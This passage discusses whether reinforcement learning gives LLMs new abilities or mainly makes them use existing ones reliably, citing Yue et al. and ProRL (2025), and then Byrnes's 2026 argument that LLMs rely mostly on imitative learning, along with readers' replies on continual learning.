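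It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities and how much it makes the model use existing ones more reliably. If a model finds the right proof once in 100 attempts, training it to choose that proof every time raises its score from 1% to 100%, even though it could already write the proof. Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Liu and colleagues found in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training let a model solve some tasks that the original model never solved, however often it tried. Both groups used models far smaller than the best commercial ones, so their results don't show whether the same is true of those models.

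Byrnes's 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* takes the sceptical side. Some readers replied that this is too simple, because later training may substantially reshape the basic concepts a model gets from text. Byrnes and some readers also disagree about whether an LLM can keep learning after its training ends, as a person does in a new job. In a comment on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a reader objected that researchers were already making progress on this, and cited a February 2026 method from Sakana AI for updating a model directly from a document. Storing a document's contents is less than learning a trade, but if later versions let a model learn an unfamiliar kind of work by doing it, Byrnes would lose one of his main reasons for expecting a different algorithm.
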